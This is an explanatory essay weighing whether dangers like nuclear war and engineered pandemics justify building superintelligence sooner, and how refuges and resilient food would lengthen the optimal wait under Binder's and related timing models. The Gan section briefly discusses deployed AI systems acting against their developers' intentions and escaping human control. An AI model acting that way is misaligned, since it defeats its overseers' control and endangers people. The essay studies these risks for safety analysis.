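# Refuges, resilient food and resilience investment as alternatives to hastening advanced AI

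## Why might other dangers be a reason to build advanced AI sooner?

A refuge is a place that people design or choose so that a group there survives a global catastrophe and can help rebuild. Resilient food is food that farmers and factories can produce in quantity when sunlight, climate or industry fails, for instance after a nuclear war has filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Refuges, resilient food and stores of knowledge for survivors all contribute to resilience, which is the capacity to survive and recover from a catastrophe, as distinct from preventing it.

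Advanced AI here means superintelligence, a system that would outdo the best human brains in practically every field, from science to social skill. Many researchers fear that the first such system could kill everyone or take control of the future away from people, and they conclude that its builders should go slowly. But a superintelligence that worked as intended might protect people from nuclear weapons and from the engineered pandemics that small groups may soon be able to start, so delay could prolong people's exposure to both. How much that exposure should count depends on whether humanity could recover from such disasters, and refuges, resilient food and other resilience measures could make recovery more likely.

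### Risks of staying and risks of moving

A family living on a flood plain faces a state risk, which accumulates with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. One year there is fairly safe, but fifty years are much less so. A person crossing a busy road faces a transition risk (sometimes called a step risk), a one-off risk in passing from one condition to another. It depends on how and when they cross, and waiting on the kerb doesn't add to it.

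The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition (or "step") risks in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the philosopher Toby Ord took up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term future. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, illustrates state risk with asteroids. Unless someone learns to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, which gives people a reason to end a state risk as soon as they can. A transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or postpone, because its size does not usually depend on how long the transition takes. The entry's clearest example is the creation of the first superintelligence.

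The entry then infers that transitions carry most of the danger, because humans cause most of the total risk and human-made risks tend to come from transitions. This does not strictly follow. Nuclear war is human-made, yet its risk accumulates year by year, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A new technology can also bring both a one-time risk when it is first used and a risk of misuse in every later year.

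The hazard rate of a state risk, the chance per year that the event happens if it has not happened yet, also changes with circumstances. In *The Precipice*, Ord called war between great powers in this decade "almost unthinkable", but in a later update he wrote that the Russian invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to conflict.

### The argument for haste

Background risk is all the state risk that humanity runs from sources other than the step to advanced AI. With that term the argument for haste has four premises:

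1. Background risk accumulates. Every year brings some chance of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.
2. Safe advanced AI would remove most of that risk.
3. Each year of delay therefore adds risk that humanity would not have run had it already built safe advanced AI.
4. So a year of delay is worth having only if it makes the step to advanced AI safer by more than the background risk of that year.

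Few people dispute premise 1, though they disagree about how large the other dangers are. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) derives premise 2 from the definition of superintelligence. It argues that an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals are those its makers intended, would be no threat itself and would be powerful enough to end the other threats. For example, it could deflect asteroids or settle people on other planets so that humanity could survive the loss of Earth. IEET's *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk* adds that it might notice cosmic dangers that humans cannot conceive of. These arguments concern what the system could do. They don't settle whether governments would let it disarm them, or whether it would serve one government against the rest, and the word "most" in the premise has to allow for those possibilities.

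The 2022 paper offers numbers for the comparison in Premise 4. For the risk of waiting, it uses Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, which total about 0.003% a year. For the benefit, it relies on guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, waiting a year removes some 300 times as much risk as it adds. The one-point figure is little more than a hunch, as the paper more or less acknowledges, but even if it were a hundred times too high, waiting would still reduce the overall risk.

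Waiting has less of an advantage once the risks from other new technologies are counted. The paper adds up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for various unforeseen or less familiar human-made dangers and gets about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.08 percentage points a year, which cuts the advantage of waiting from 300-fold to about twelvefold. The paper treats these dangers as separate steps and considers them the strongest argument for acceleration, because a civilisation that builds superintelligence first has to get through only that dangerous step unaided, rather than all of them as it would if superintelligence came last.

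Long delays have two other drawbacks. Safety research probably yields less each year as researchers solve the easier problems, so at some point the harms of waiting another year outweigh the benefits. Estimating when that happens requires a formal model of timing. Waiting also does not guarantee safer AI. If computer chips keep getting cheaper in the meantime, more groups will be able to build a superintelligence, including some that can't afford a safety team, and a race is harder to restrain when more groups are in it.

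### Why the lost time itself hardly counts

Besides reducing safety, delaying advanced AI means more years of worse lives, if the technology would make life far better. The four premises leave out this second loss. On the impersonal view, which counts the lives of possible future people as well as those of people now alive, there is a good reason for this.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by making the loss from delaying space settlement look as large as possible. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, holds about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that about 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around an average one. The supercluster could then hold about 10<sup>23</sup> people, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives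 a second. These figures appear to imply that a utilitarian should put faster technological progress above everything else.

He then turned the argument round. The galaxies will last for billions of years, while any delay that people can now influence is a matter of years or decades, so never reaching that future is far worse than reaching it late. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He does not show the calculation, but it is simple. One percentage point of risk reduces the future's expected value by a hundredth, and if the future lasts a billion years at a steady value, a hundredth of it is ten million years' worth.

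By the same calculation, a one-year delay loses one part in a billion of the future's value. Ord estimates that all natural existential risks, including asteroids and volcanoes, total about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. So even the smallest component of background risk carries an expected loss a thousand times as large as that from the lost year itself. On the impersonal view, then, almost all the expected loss from delay comes from the chance that something irreversible happens in the meantime.

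Bostrom's result assumes that the value of lives adds up without diminishing as they become more numerous, and that the future is not discounted much. With a steady discount of 3% a year (my illustrative figure, not Bostrom's), reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about four months. The length of the future matters less. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a species of typical lifespan would have about a million years left, and even then a percentage point is worth a delay of 10,000 years. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost by arriving late, but many writers now use it for the loss of the whole future.

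A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist. On this view, delay matters a great deal, because those people age and die in the meantime. Bostrom concluded that someone who holds this view should put more weight on speed.

### Catastrophes with and without a way back

If permanent loss is what counts, the argument for building advanced AI sooner needs to distinguish absorbing catastrophes from recoverable ones. An absorbing catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The term comes from probability theory, where a process can enter an absorbing state but never leave it. The category closely matches Bostrom's existential risk, an outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A recoverable catastrophe is one after which civilisation rebuilds, however many people it kills.

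The number of deaths does not determine whether a catastrophe is absorbing. Ord gave Fitch two examples of absorbing catastrophes that leave people alive: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors' descendants remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime can never be overthrown.

Two wars could each kill nine people in ten but have very different long-term effects. After the first, soils and climate never recover, and the survivors' descendants forage until the species dies out. After the second, the survivors keep farming in a few regions, and their descendants rebuild over a thousand years and eventually face the same decision about advanced AI. A safe superintelligence would have prevented either war, so premise 2 holds in both cases, but the value of prevention differs enormously. Preventing the first war would have saved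 the whole future. Preventing the second would have saved more than seven billion lives and a thousand years, and on Bostrom's scale a thousand years is worth one ten-thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk. Premise 3 therefore depends on which war the world is exposed to. A decade of delay adds to the risk that matters on the impersonal view if the world is exposed to the first war, but if it is exposed only to the second, the delay adds a great deal of expected death and hardly any permanent loss.

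Many people will find that a repellent way to talk about seven billion deaths. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's 2002 typology on this ground, arguing that he set the bar for existential risk needlessly high and so placed historic mass violence among the merely "endurable" risks. This is a strong objection to the inference that recoverable catastrophes deserve little attention, but a weaker one to the claim that they are a poor reason to risk the whole future on an early superintelligence.

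Calling a catastrophe recoverable also implies more than that some people survive it. The rebuilt world might be poorer, more suspicious or less free, and might handle the transition to advanced AI worse than the present one would. Ord thinks that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk, mostly because such a war makes other dangers worse. On the other hand, humanity could learn from its mistakes after a recoverable catastrophe, which Ord told Fitch is impossible after an existential one.

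The part of background risk that belongs in premise 3 is thus a product:

yearly chance of permanent ruin = yearly chance of the catastrophe × chance that humanity never recovers from it

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and that humanity would fail to recover one time in ten. The yearly chance of permanent ruin is then 0.1%. Prevention makes the catastrophe less likely, while resilience makes recovery more likely. If resilience halves the chance of failing to recover, it halves the chance of permanent ruin, even though the catastrophe is as likely as before. Ord's estimate of one in a thousand for nuclear war this century already combines the two chances. It is his estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes permanent ruin, which is far lower than the chance of a nuclear war. If humanity would very probably recover from a nuclear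 war, the danger of one gives little reason to hurry AI, but it also leaves little permanent risk for resilience to remove.

### The resilience reply

According to the resilience reply, dangers do accumulate and safe advanced AI might end them, but preparing for catastrophes could weaken the case for hurrying. With good enough preparation, people could recover from some catastrophes that would now be irreversible. That would lower the permanent part of each year's background risk, so a smaller gain in safety would justify another year of waiting. An early form of this idea appears in the 2022 paper on AI timelines, which suggests that reducing other existential risks might let humanity safely delay superintelligence if the alignment problem needed more time. The three main kinds of preparation are refuges, where a group could outlast a disaster; resilient food, which could keep far more people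 alive when ordinary harvests fail; and stores of knowledge, from which survivors could restart farming, medicine and industry. These measures can work without preventing a war or a pandemic, but they need survivors who are free to use them, so they would help little against a pathogen that reaches everyone or against Ord's world in chains.

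## How much longer could we wait if catastrophes were recoverable?

If resilience halved the permanent part of background risk, the best time to build a superintelligence would be about seven years later on one set of assumptions and more than sixty years later on another. Both figures come from a short timing model that Binder published in 2021. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of how regulators could pace AI companies, uses the same condition for when further delay is worthwhile. Gan credits the condition to Binder and to a 2026 paper by Bostrom, whose model also weighs the years of life that people now alive might gain.

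### The best moment to build

In Binder's model, humanity chooses the year T in which to build a superintelligence, aiming only to maximize the chance of a good long-term future. Before year T, an unrecoverable catastrophe from another source may occur, at a constant hazard rate d. In year T, the superintelligence may be misaligned, which the model treats as extinction. Safety research lowers the chance of misalignment from p<sub>0</sub> today, at a rate of k per year.

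The chance of getting through T years without an absorbing catastrophe is e<sup>−dT</sup>. The chance that the system is then safe is 1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−kT</sup>. Success requires both, so the two chances multiply:

success(T) = e<sup>−dT</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−kT</sup>)

One more year of waiting changes both factors. It takes away a fraction d of the chance of success, because an absorbing catastrophe may happen in that year. It also raises the chance that the system is safe. If AI risk currently stands at p, a year of research lowers it by about kp, and as a fraction of the present chance of safety, 1 − p, that is a gain of kp/(1 − p). Waiting therefore pays as long as

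kp/(1 − p) > d

The gain shrinks every year as p falls, while the loss stays the same. The two are equal when kp = d(1 − p), which rearranges to

p = d/(d + k)

This is the AI risk at which humanity should stop waiting and build. The starting risk p<sub>0</sub> affects only how long p takes to fall to this level, which is (1/k) × ln(p<sub>0</sub>/p) years. In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, so the formula gives 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a gamble of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

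The condition makes the fourth premise of the argument for haste more precise. That premise compared a year's gain in safety with a year's background risk, but the gain should be measured relative to the chance that things go well. If AI risk is 50%, a one-point improvement raises the chance of safety from 50% to 51%. That is a relative gain of a fiftieth, enough to outweigh a background risk of up to about 2% a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* offers a rougher rule: delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high relative to all other existential risk. But this holds only if research reduces AI risk. If research left it at 50%, each year of waiting would add background risk with no gain in safety.

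The answer depends heavily on the assumption that research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. If it instead removed one percentage point a year from a starting risk of 50%, as the same paper guessed, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk reached zero after fifty years, even with a background risk of 0.08% a year. Progress might also come in bursts, in which case a year when waiting looks like a mistake could come just before a breakthrough. The condition therefore finds the best moment among nearby ones and can miss a better one much later.

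### Adding resilience to the model

Binder's model has no term for resilience. The extension below, which is not Binder's, adds one, and its first example keeps Binder's figures for the background hazard and the yearly fall in AI risk. Suppose that resilience measures reach a share s of the background hazard, and that within that share they make a fraction r of the catastrophes recoverable. The hazard that remains is

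d(1 − sr)

Here d already excludes catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered anyway, so r is the fraction of otherwise permanent catastrophes that a measure makes recoverable. Because s and r multiply, moderate shortfalls in each compound. A measure that works four times in five against a third of the hazard lowers d by only 27%. Halving d requires a measure that works about seven times in ten against seven-tenths of the hazard.

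Suppose AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Building now succeeds 90% of the time. The best policy is to wait about 23 years, which raises the chance of success to about 96.7%. If resilience halves the hazard to 0.05%, the best wait becomes about 30 years and the chance of success rises to about 98.0%.

Most of that improvement comes from making the original 23-year wait safer. If people installed the same resilience and still built after 23 years, they would succeed about 97.9% of the time. Waiting the extra seven years adds only about 0.15 of a percentage point.

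Each further halving of the hazard lengthens the best wait by about 0.69/k years, or seven years when k is 10%. So even a tenfold cut, to 0.01% a year, would extend the wait to only about 46 years.

### When resilience reverses the decision

Resilience matters more for the decision if it turns "build now" into "wait". Building now is best when today's AI risk is already at or below d/(d + k). Solving for d gives the line:

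d ≥ k × p<sub>0</sub>/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)

With p<sub>0</sub> and k both at 10%, building at once is the best policy if the background hazard is above about 1.1% a year. Someone who estimates that hazard at 1.5% should therefore build at once. If resilience halves it to 0.75%, the best policy is to wait about 3.6 years. The table gives this case and others, all with a starting AI risk of 10%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk (k) | Background hazard (d) | Best wait | AI risk when built | Chance of success |
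|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 23 years | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 0.075% | 26 years | 0.7% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 30 years | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 1.5% | none | 10% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0.75% | 3.6 years | 7.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.5 years | 9.1% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 74 years | 4.8% | 91.8% |

Near the threshold, the best policy can change even when little is at stake. Going from 1.5% to 0.75% changes the best policy but raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point.

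A hazard of 1.1% a year is also very high: over a century, it would give a two-in-three chance of permanent ruin from sources other than the step to advanced AI. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, lists some of the gloomier published estimates. The highest is the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 estimate of a 50% chance that civilisation collapses by 2100, which is about 0.7% a year if spread evenly. Even if every such collapse were permanent, that would be below 1.1%. So for anyone who accepts 10% for both AI figures, waiting is already right, and resilience can only make the wait longer and safer. The next section examines the evidence on how large the hazard is and how much of it is permanent.

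The line falls to plausible levels if safety research is slow. With k at 1%, it is about 0.11% a year, almost exactly Binder's background hazard. At that hazard, the best wait is 9.5 years, but it gains only about a twentieth of a percentage point over building now, too little to distinguish from zero with inputs this rough. If the hazard is halved, the best wait becomes 74 years. That figure should not be taken literally, because it assumes three generations of steady slow progress, but the resilience reply is strongest in this kind of case, where safety research is slow and the background hazard can be cut.

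One participant in an online debate about pausing AI considered a case close to slow research. They wrote that if background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk is 10% today, a ten-year delay makes sense only if it brings AI risk below 9%. In the model, that break-even point corresponds to a k of about 1%. If the background risk were halved, AI risk would need to fall only to about 9.5%.

The line is also low for people who think advanced AI is already fairly safe. If today's AI risk is only 1% and k is 10%, the line is 0.1% a year. Someone who believes this and accepts Binder's background hazard is right at the line, and halving the hazard would give them a reason to wait seven years.

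### How fast safety research works

Everything above depends heavily on k, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan's scenario assumes it removes 8.3% of all later hazard per month, or about 64% over a year. Gan based this figure on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than on data. The group thinks that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and that a regime of outside risk assessors with a government cap could cut it to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a twelve-month pause and solved for the research productivity that would produce the drop.

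If research is that fast, resilience hardly affects the timing. Halving the background hazard would then lengthen the best wait by about eight months instead of seven years, because AI risk would fall so quickly that even a fairly high background hazard would have little time to do damage.

In Gan's model, AI poses both transition and state risks. Training a stronger model creates a transition risk, which stops during a pause. Models already in use create a state risk, which continues because each month gives them more chances to act against their developers' intentions. In the scenario, this state risk starts at about 0.24% a month, and a twelve-month pause adds roughly a 1.8% chance of catastrophe, even though research lowers the monthly risk during the pause. That is eighteen times Binder's figure for a year of background risk.

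Refuges and resilient food would probably do little against an AI system that had escaped human control and could act against the survivors. If a pause comes only after such systems exist, the share of the hazard that resilience can reduce, s, might therefore be about a twentieth. The scenario's numbers follow from the 75% figure, but Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. If the hazard is scaled down to match a 10% risk at full speed, the risk added by the pause falls to about 0.14%, still slightly more than the risk from all other dangers combined over a year. Resilience therefore helps more with a delay that starts early, before dangerous systems are in use.

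The long waits in the table also require everyone to wait. Binder's model has a single decision-maker and no rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country's frontier stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A country that can wait only one year without losing its lead gets almost nothing from a policy that works best with a thirty-year wait. Halving the background hazard would still lower its risk during that year by 0.05 percentage points.

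### Governments face a larger hazard than humanity does

Most of those who could build a superintelligence care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals, than about humanity's. Binder observes that such actors should use a higher value of d, because a government, for example, can be destroyed in a nuclear war that humanity survives. Suppose a government puts its chance of being destroyed at 1% a year. With k at 10%, it would be rational for it to build at an AI risk of about 9%, while the best point for humanity is about 1%.

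Resilience widens this gap. A refuge in New Zealand or a stockpile of seeds may turn a permanent catastrophe into a recoverable one for the species, but it does nothing for a government whose capital has been destroyed. Humanity's best point falls from 1% to 0.5%, while the government's stays at 9%. To matter to a government, resilience would have to preserve its own state, people and institutions, which is much harder.

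Binder uses the same gap to argue that safety research can be counterproductive. Suppose a published technique lowers AI risk from 12% to 6%, which is below the level at which the frightened government builds but well above the level at which humanity should. The government may then build years earlier than it would have, and total risk can rise. Resilience may likewise fail to buy time, because governments and companies will decide whether to wait, and resilience changes humanity's best policy without necessarily changing theirs.

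### A recovered world may not get the same chance again

So far the extension has assumed that a recoverable catastrophe does no long-run harm. Another participant in online debate about pausing AI gave a reason to doubt this. This person would accept an existential risk of about 0.1% to avoid a year of delay, but only about 0.002% if the deaths of people now alive were the sole harm from delay. Most of the difference came from their guess that there is about a 1% chance each year of a shock after which people would develop powerful AI under worse government.

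A second addition to the model is w, the share of its chance of success that humanity loses in a catastrophe from which it recovers. With a resilience programme, the permanent hazard becomes d(1 − sr(1 − w)). A programme that would halve the hazard if w were zero cuts it by 45% if w is 10% and by 25% if w is 50%. With w at 50%, the best wait is 26 years instead of 30.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnology of the following century again. A century of 0.1% annual risk would reduce the chance of success by about a tenth, which gives a rough estimate of 10% for w. But w could be higher if the rebuilt world had less easily mined fuel and more distrust between nations, or negative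 if the survivors had learned to be careful.

This also means counting catastrophes that d left out. If a catastrophe from which humanity would recover anyway has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each one lowers the chance of success by a tenth, the expected loss is 0.1% a year, which equals Binder's entire background hazard. Saving a few thousand people in a refuge would not reduce this loss. It shrinks only if the survivors are numerous and organised enough to rebuild quickly without losing too much of what people had learned about building AI safely.

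### Why the wait has to end

Binder shows that if some background hazard lasts, humanity should eventually build a superintelligence however dangerous it is. A constant hazard makes extinction certain in the end, and any gamble is better than that. The same reasoning limits how long the wait can last. Building today succeeds with probability 1 − p<sub>0</sub>. Waiting T years succeeds with probability e<sup>−dT</sup> at most, even if research by then has removed all the AI risk. Waiting therefore can't be best unless

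T ≤ (1/d) × ln(1/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>))

With a starting AI risk of 10% and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the limit on waiting is about 105 years, whatever safety research achieves. Resilience that halves the hazard doubles the limit to about 210 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the geological record and the survival of other mammals, that natural existential risks total less than one in 870,000 a year. If those were the only risks left, the limit would be at least 90,000 years.

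Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more general version of this result, which appears to count against any policy of waiting. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology. Some inventions raise it, such as the means to engineer pathogens, and others lower it, such as vaccines. Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is e<sup>−X</sup>. That chance is above zero only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite.

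They then rewrite the sum so that it runs over levels of technology instead of years. Humanity bears each level's hazard for as long as it stays at that level. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers cumulative risk, even when the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary spurt of progress makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way. Permanent stagnation is the worst case, because it freezes the hazard at its present level, and a constant hazard is eventually fatal.

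Their second model explains why the hazard might fall. As a society grows richer, extra consumption matters less to it and its future is worth more, so it becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then declines, as pollution sometimes has while countries grew richer. In their illustration, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

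Neither model includes transition risk, which is the main reason for going slowly with AI. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it, the result becomes ambiguous. If each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, developing it sooner doesn't change that risk. If doing several risky things at once is more dangerous than doing them in turn, speed can raise the total. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) balances the two effects and concludes that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The rate stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all", according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper.

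Only perfect resilience could make stopping progress for good the safest course, and some hazard will always remain even with the best refuges and food plans. But resilience can lower the safest speed. In a simplified version of the model, which is not in their paper, each step of progress carries state risk in proportion to the time it takes and transition risk in proportion to its speed. The safest speed is then proportional to the square root of the state hazard. Halving the hazard lowers the safest speed by 29%, and removing nine-tenths of it lowers the speed by 68%. If going faster adds no transition risk, faster remains safer, but resilience reduces the margin.

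Their economic model also implies that resilience could reduce effort on safety. Its decision-maker weighs safety against consumption, and when technology becomes less dangerous for any given effort, the best response is to make less effort. With their parameters, once the decision-maker has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, halving the danger at every level of technology lowers the actual hazard by only about 13%. This figure is calculated from their formula and ignores the change in the value of the future. In their illustration, these sacrifices start about 25 years from now, and until then the hazard would fall by half. Governments may not behave like this decision-maker, but a world that trusted its refuges might well put less work into preventing nuclear war.

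These economists and Binder disagree less than they seem to. The economists study an acceleration of all technology together, and they say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. A society could therefore grow quickly and still delay superintelligence. In Binder's model, safety improves with time because researchers keep working while nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in the economists' basic model it improves only when society moves to a higher level of technology. The economists also give an example in which safety does improve with time, and there a faster rise in dangerous technology can outpace it and reduce a good chance of survival to zero. The case for delaying superintelligence thus depends on there being safety work that people can do before they build it. If most of the useful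 work requires experience with ever stronger systems, waiting helps much less.

### If the danger never passes

Binder's formula assumes that a safe superintelligence ends the danger completely. Thorstad thinks the wider idea behind this assumption is not well supported. He calls it the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk will stay high for some centuries and then, if humanity survives, drop to a very low level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that others had mostly asserted the hypothesis without much defence, but they argue for it on the grounds that richer societies are more willing to pay for safety. Their argument holds only if the benefit from consumption has an upper limit. Without that limit, the hazard in their model falls too slowly, or not at all, and a catastrophe is certain.

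The expected value of the future depends heavily on whether existential risk eventually falls. In Thorstad's simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value and the same chance of being the last. If that chance is 20%, the expected future is worth four centuries. If it stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the future is worth about 640 centuries.

Suppose the doubt is justified and a hazard m remains each year after a successful transition. If a year of life is worth the same before and after, a safe superintelligence now buys an expected 1/m years instead of an unlimited future, and the years spent waiting have some value of their own. Repeating Binder's calculation with these changes gives the best moment to build as

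p = (d − m)/(d + k)

The safety case for building superintelligence depends only on the difference between today's hazard and the hazard that would persist after the transition. If a superintelligence would remove just half of a 0.1% hazard, the best wait grows from 23 years to about 30, the same increase as if resilience halved the hazard. If it would remove none, no AI risk is worth taking for the sake of safety. Resilience could also remove the safety case entirely by lowering today's hazard towards the level that would persist after the transition.

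The effect mostly disappears if life after the transition would be far better or far more populous than life before it. If each later year were worth ten times as much, the remaining hazard would count for only a tenth as much in the formula, and the best wait would return to roughly 24 years. For someone who takes the impersonal view and expects humanity to settle other planets, whether catastrophes are recoverable therefore makes little difference to the timing.

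Doubt about the time of perils also reduces the value of resilience. In Thorstad's simplest model, halving the risk in one century is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk started at 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk in every future century is worth five centuries, so a refuge that people maintain permanently is worth ten times as much as one they abandon after a hundred years. Both values are far smaller than the astronomical stakes that make existential risk seem to outweigh everything else.

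If the time of perils is real, halving a 20% risk per century for two centuries, after which the risk falls to 0.1% per century, is worth about 170 centuries, compared with about one if the risk never falls. So resilience is worth most to people who expect something to make the world safe later, and many of them expect a well-built superintelligence to do that.

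## How large is the background risk, and which part of it is permanent?

Binder's background hazard of 0.1% a year was an assumption. Working out the real figure requires estimates, for each hazard, of the yearly chance that it happens and the chance that humanity never recovers if it does. Some data exist on the first chance for eruptions, asteroids and natural plagues. The second is a matter of judgement for every hazard, because humanity has never yet failed to recover.

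### What human survival shows about natural hazards

Any list of natural dangers may leave out one that nobody has thought of, so Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked which extinction rates are consistent with humanity's survival so far. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be one in a million, so they treat higher rates as all but ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but not absurd. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the one-in-ten bound falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

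Only species that survive can study their own fossils, which might make past extinction risk look lower than it was. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, then any species that dates its own fossils will find a long history behind it, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways and found that it changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, as long as science could by luck have arisen early. This is because when extinction rates are high, the species that survive to develop science are mostly those that developed it fast, so they would find a short history behind them. The bounds fail only if science always takes nearly the same time to develop, and that time is almost 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa over 100,000 years before modern behaviour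 became widespread in Europe.

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, so it leaves out nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Modern conditions can also make natural dangers worse, since air travel spreads diseases further and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound also applies only to extinction. Early humans had no industrial civilisation to lose, so their survival is no evidence that people could rebuild one.

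### Eruptions and asteroids

Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often the largest natural disasters happen. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those of 5 km or more about once in six million. Estimates for eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material vary far more. One gives an interval of 1.1 million years. A later one gives 17,000 years, which would mean a chance of about 0.6% per century.

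The largest eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. Humanity would therefore probably survive another eruption of that size, though the evidence is weaker for a world that feeds eight billion people from annual harvests.

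Ord puts the chance of permanent ruin from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 per century. If the 17,000-year interval is right, his figure implies that about one such eruption in sixty would cause permanent ruin. If the interval is 1.1 million years, nearly every one would have to, so his figure makes sense only with the newer dating. For asteroids he estimates one in a million per century, in part because astronomers have found most of the large ones near the Earth. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a civilisation-threatening eruption in the next century is about 100 times as likely as an asteroid or comet impact of that severity.

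### Forecasts for dangers without a track record

For the other hazards, the main sources are Ord's judgements in *The Precipice* and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The superforecasters had a proven record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Those totals include AI, which both groups rated the largest named source of extinction risk.

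The table converts the forecasts without AI into yearly rates by spreading the tournament's figures evenly over the 78 years to 2100 and Ord's over a century. The experts are 13 nuclear specialists in the first row and seven biorisk specialists in the rows on pandemics. The superforecasters' figures and most of Ord's come from Hadshar, who wrote up part of the tournament with its organisers.

| Hazard (chances in a million per year) | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Permanent ruin: Ord |
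|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 510 | 1,030 | 9.5 | 71 | 10 |
| Eruptions, asteroids and other natural hazards except disease | 6 | – | 0.6 | – | 1 |
| Natural pandemics | 130 | 110 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 100 | 380 | 1.3 | 130 | 330 |
| Other human-made dangers except AI | – | – | – | – | 550 |

Ord's column adds up to about 900 in a million, or 0.09% a year, close to Binder's assumption. The superforecasters' extinction column adds up to about 12 in a million. The two columns are almost identical on nuclear weapons. They differ on engineered pandemics, where Ord's figure is about 250 times the superforecasters', and on Ord's last row, which covers climate change, other environmental damage, and less familiar or wholly unforeseen technologies. Ord's category is also broader, since permanent ruin includes collapses that leave millions of people alive.

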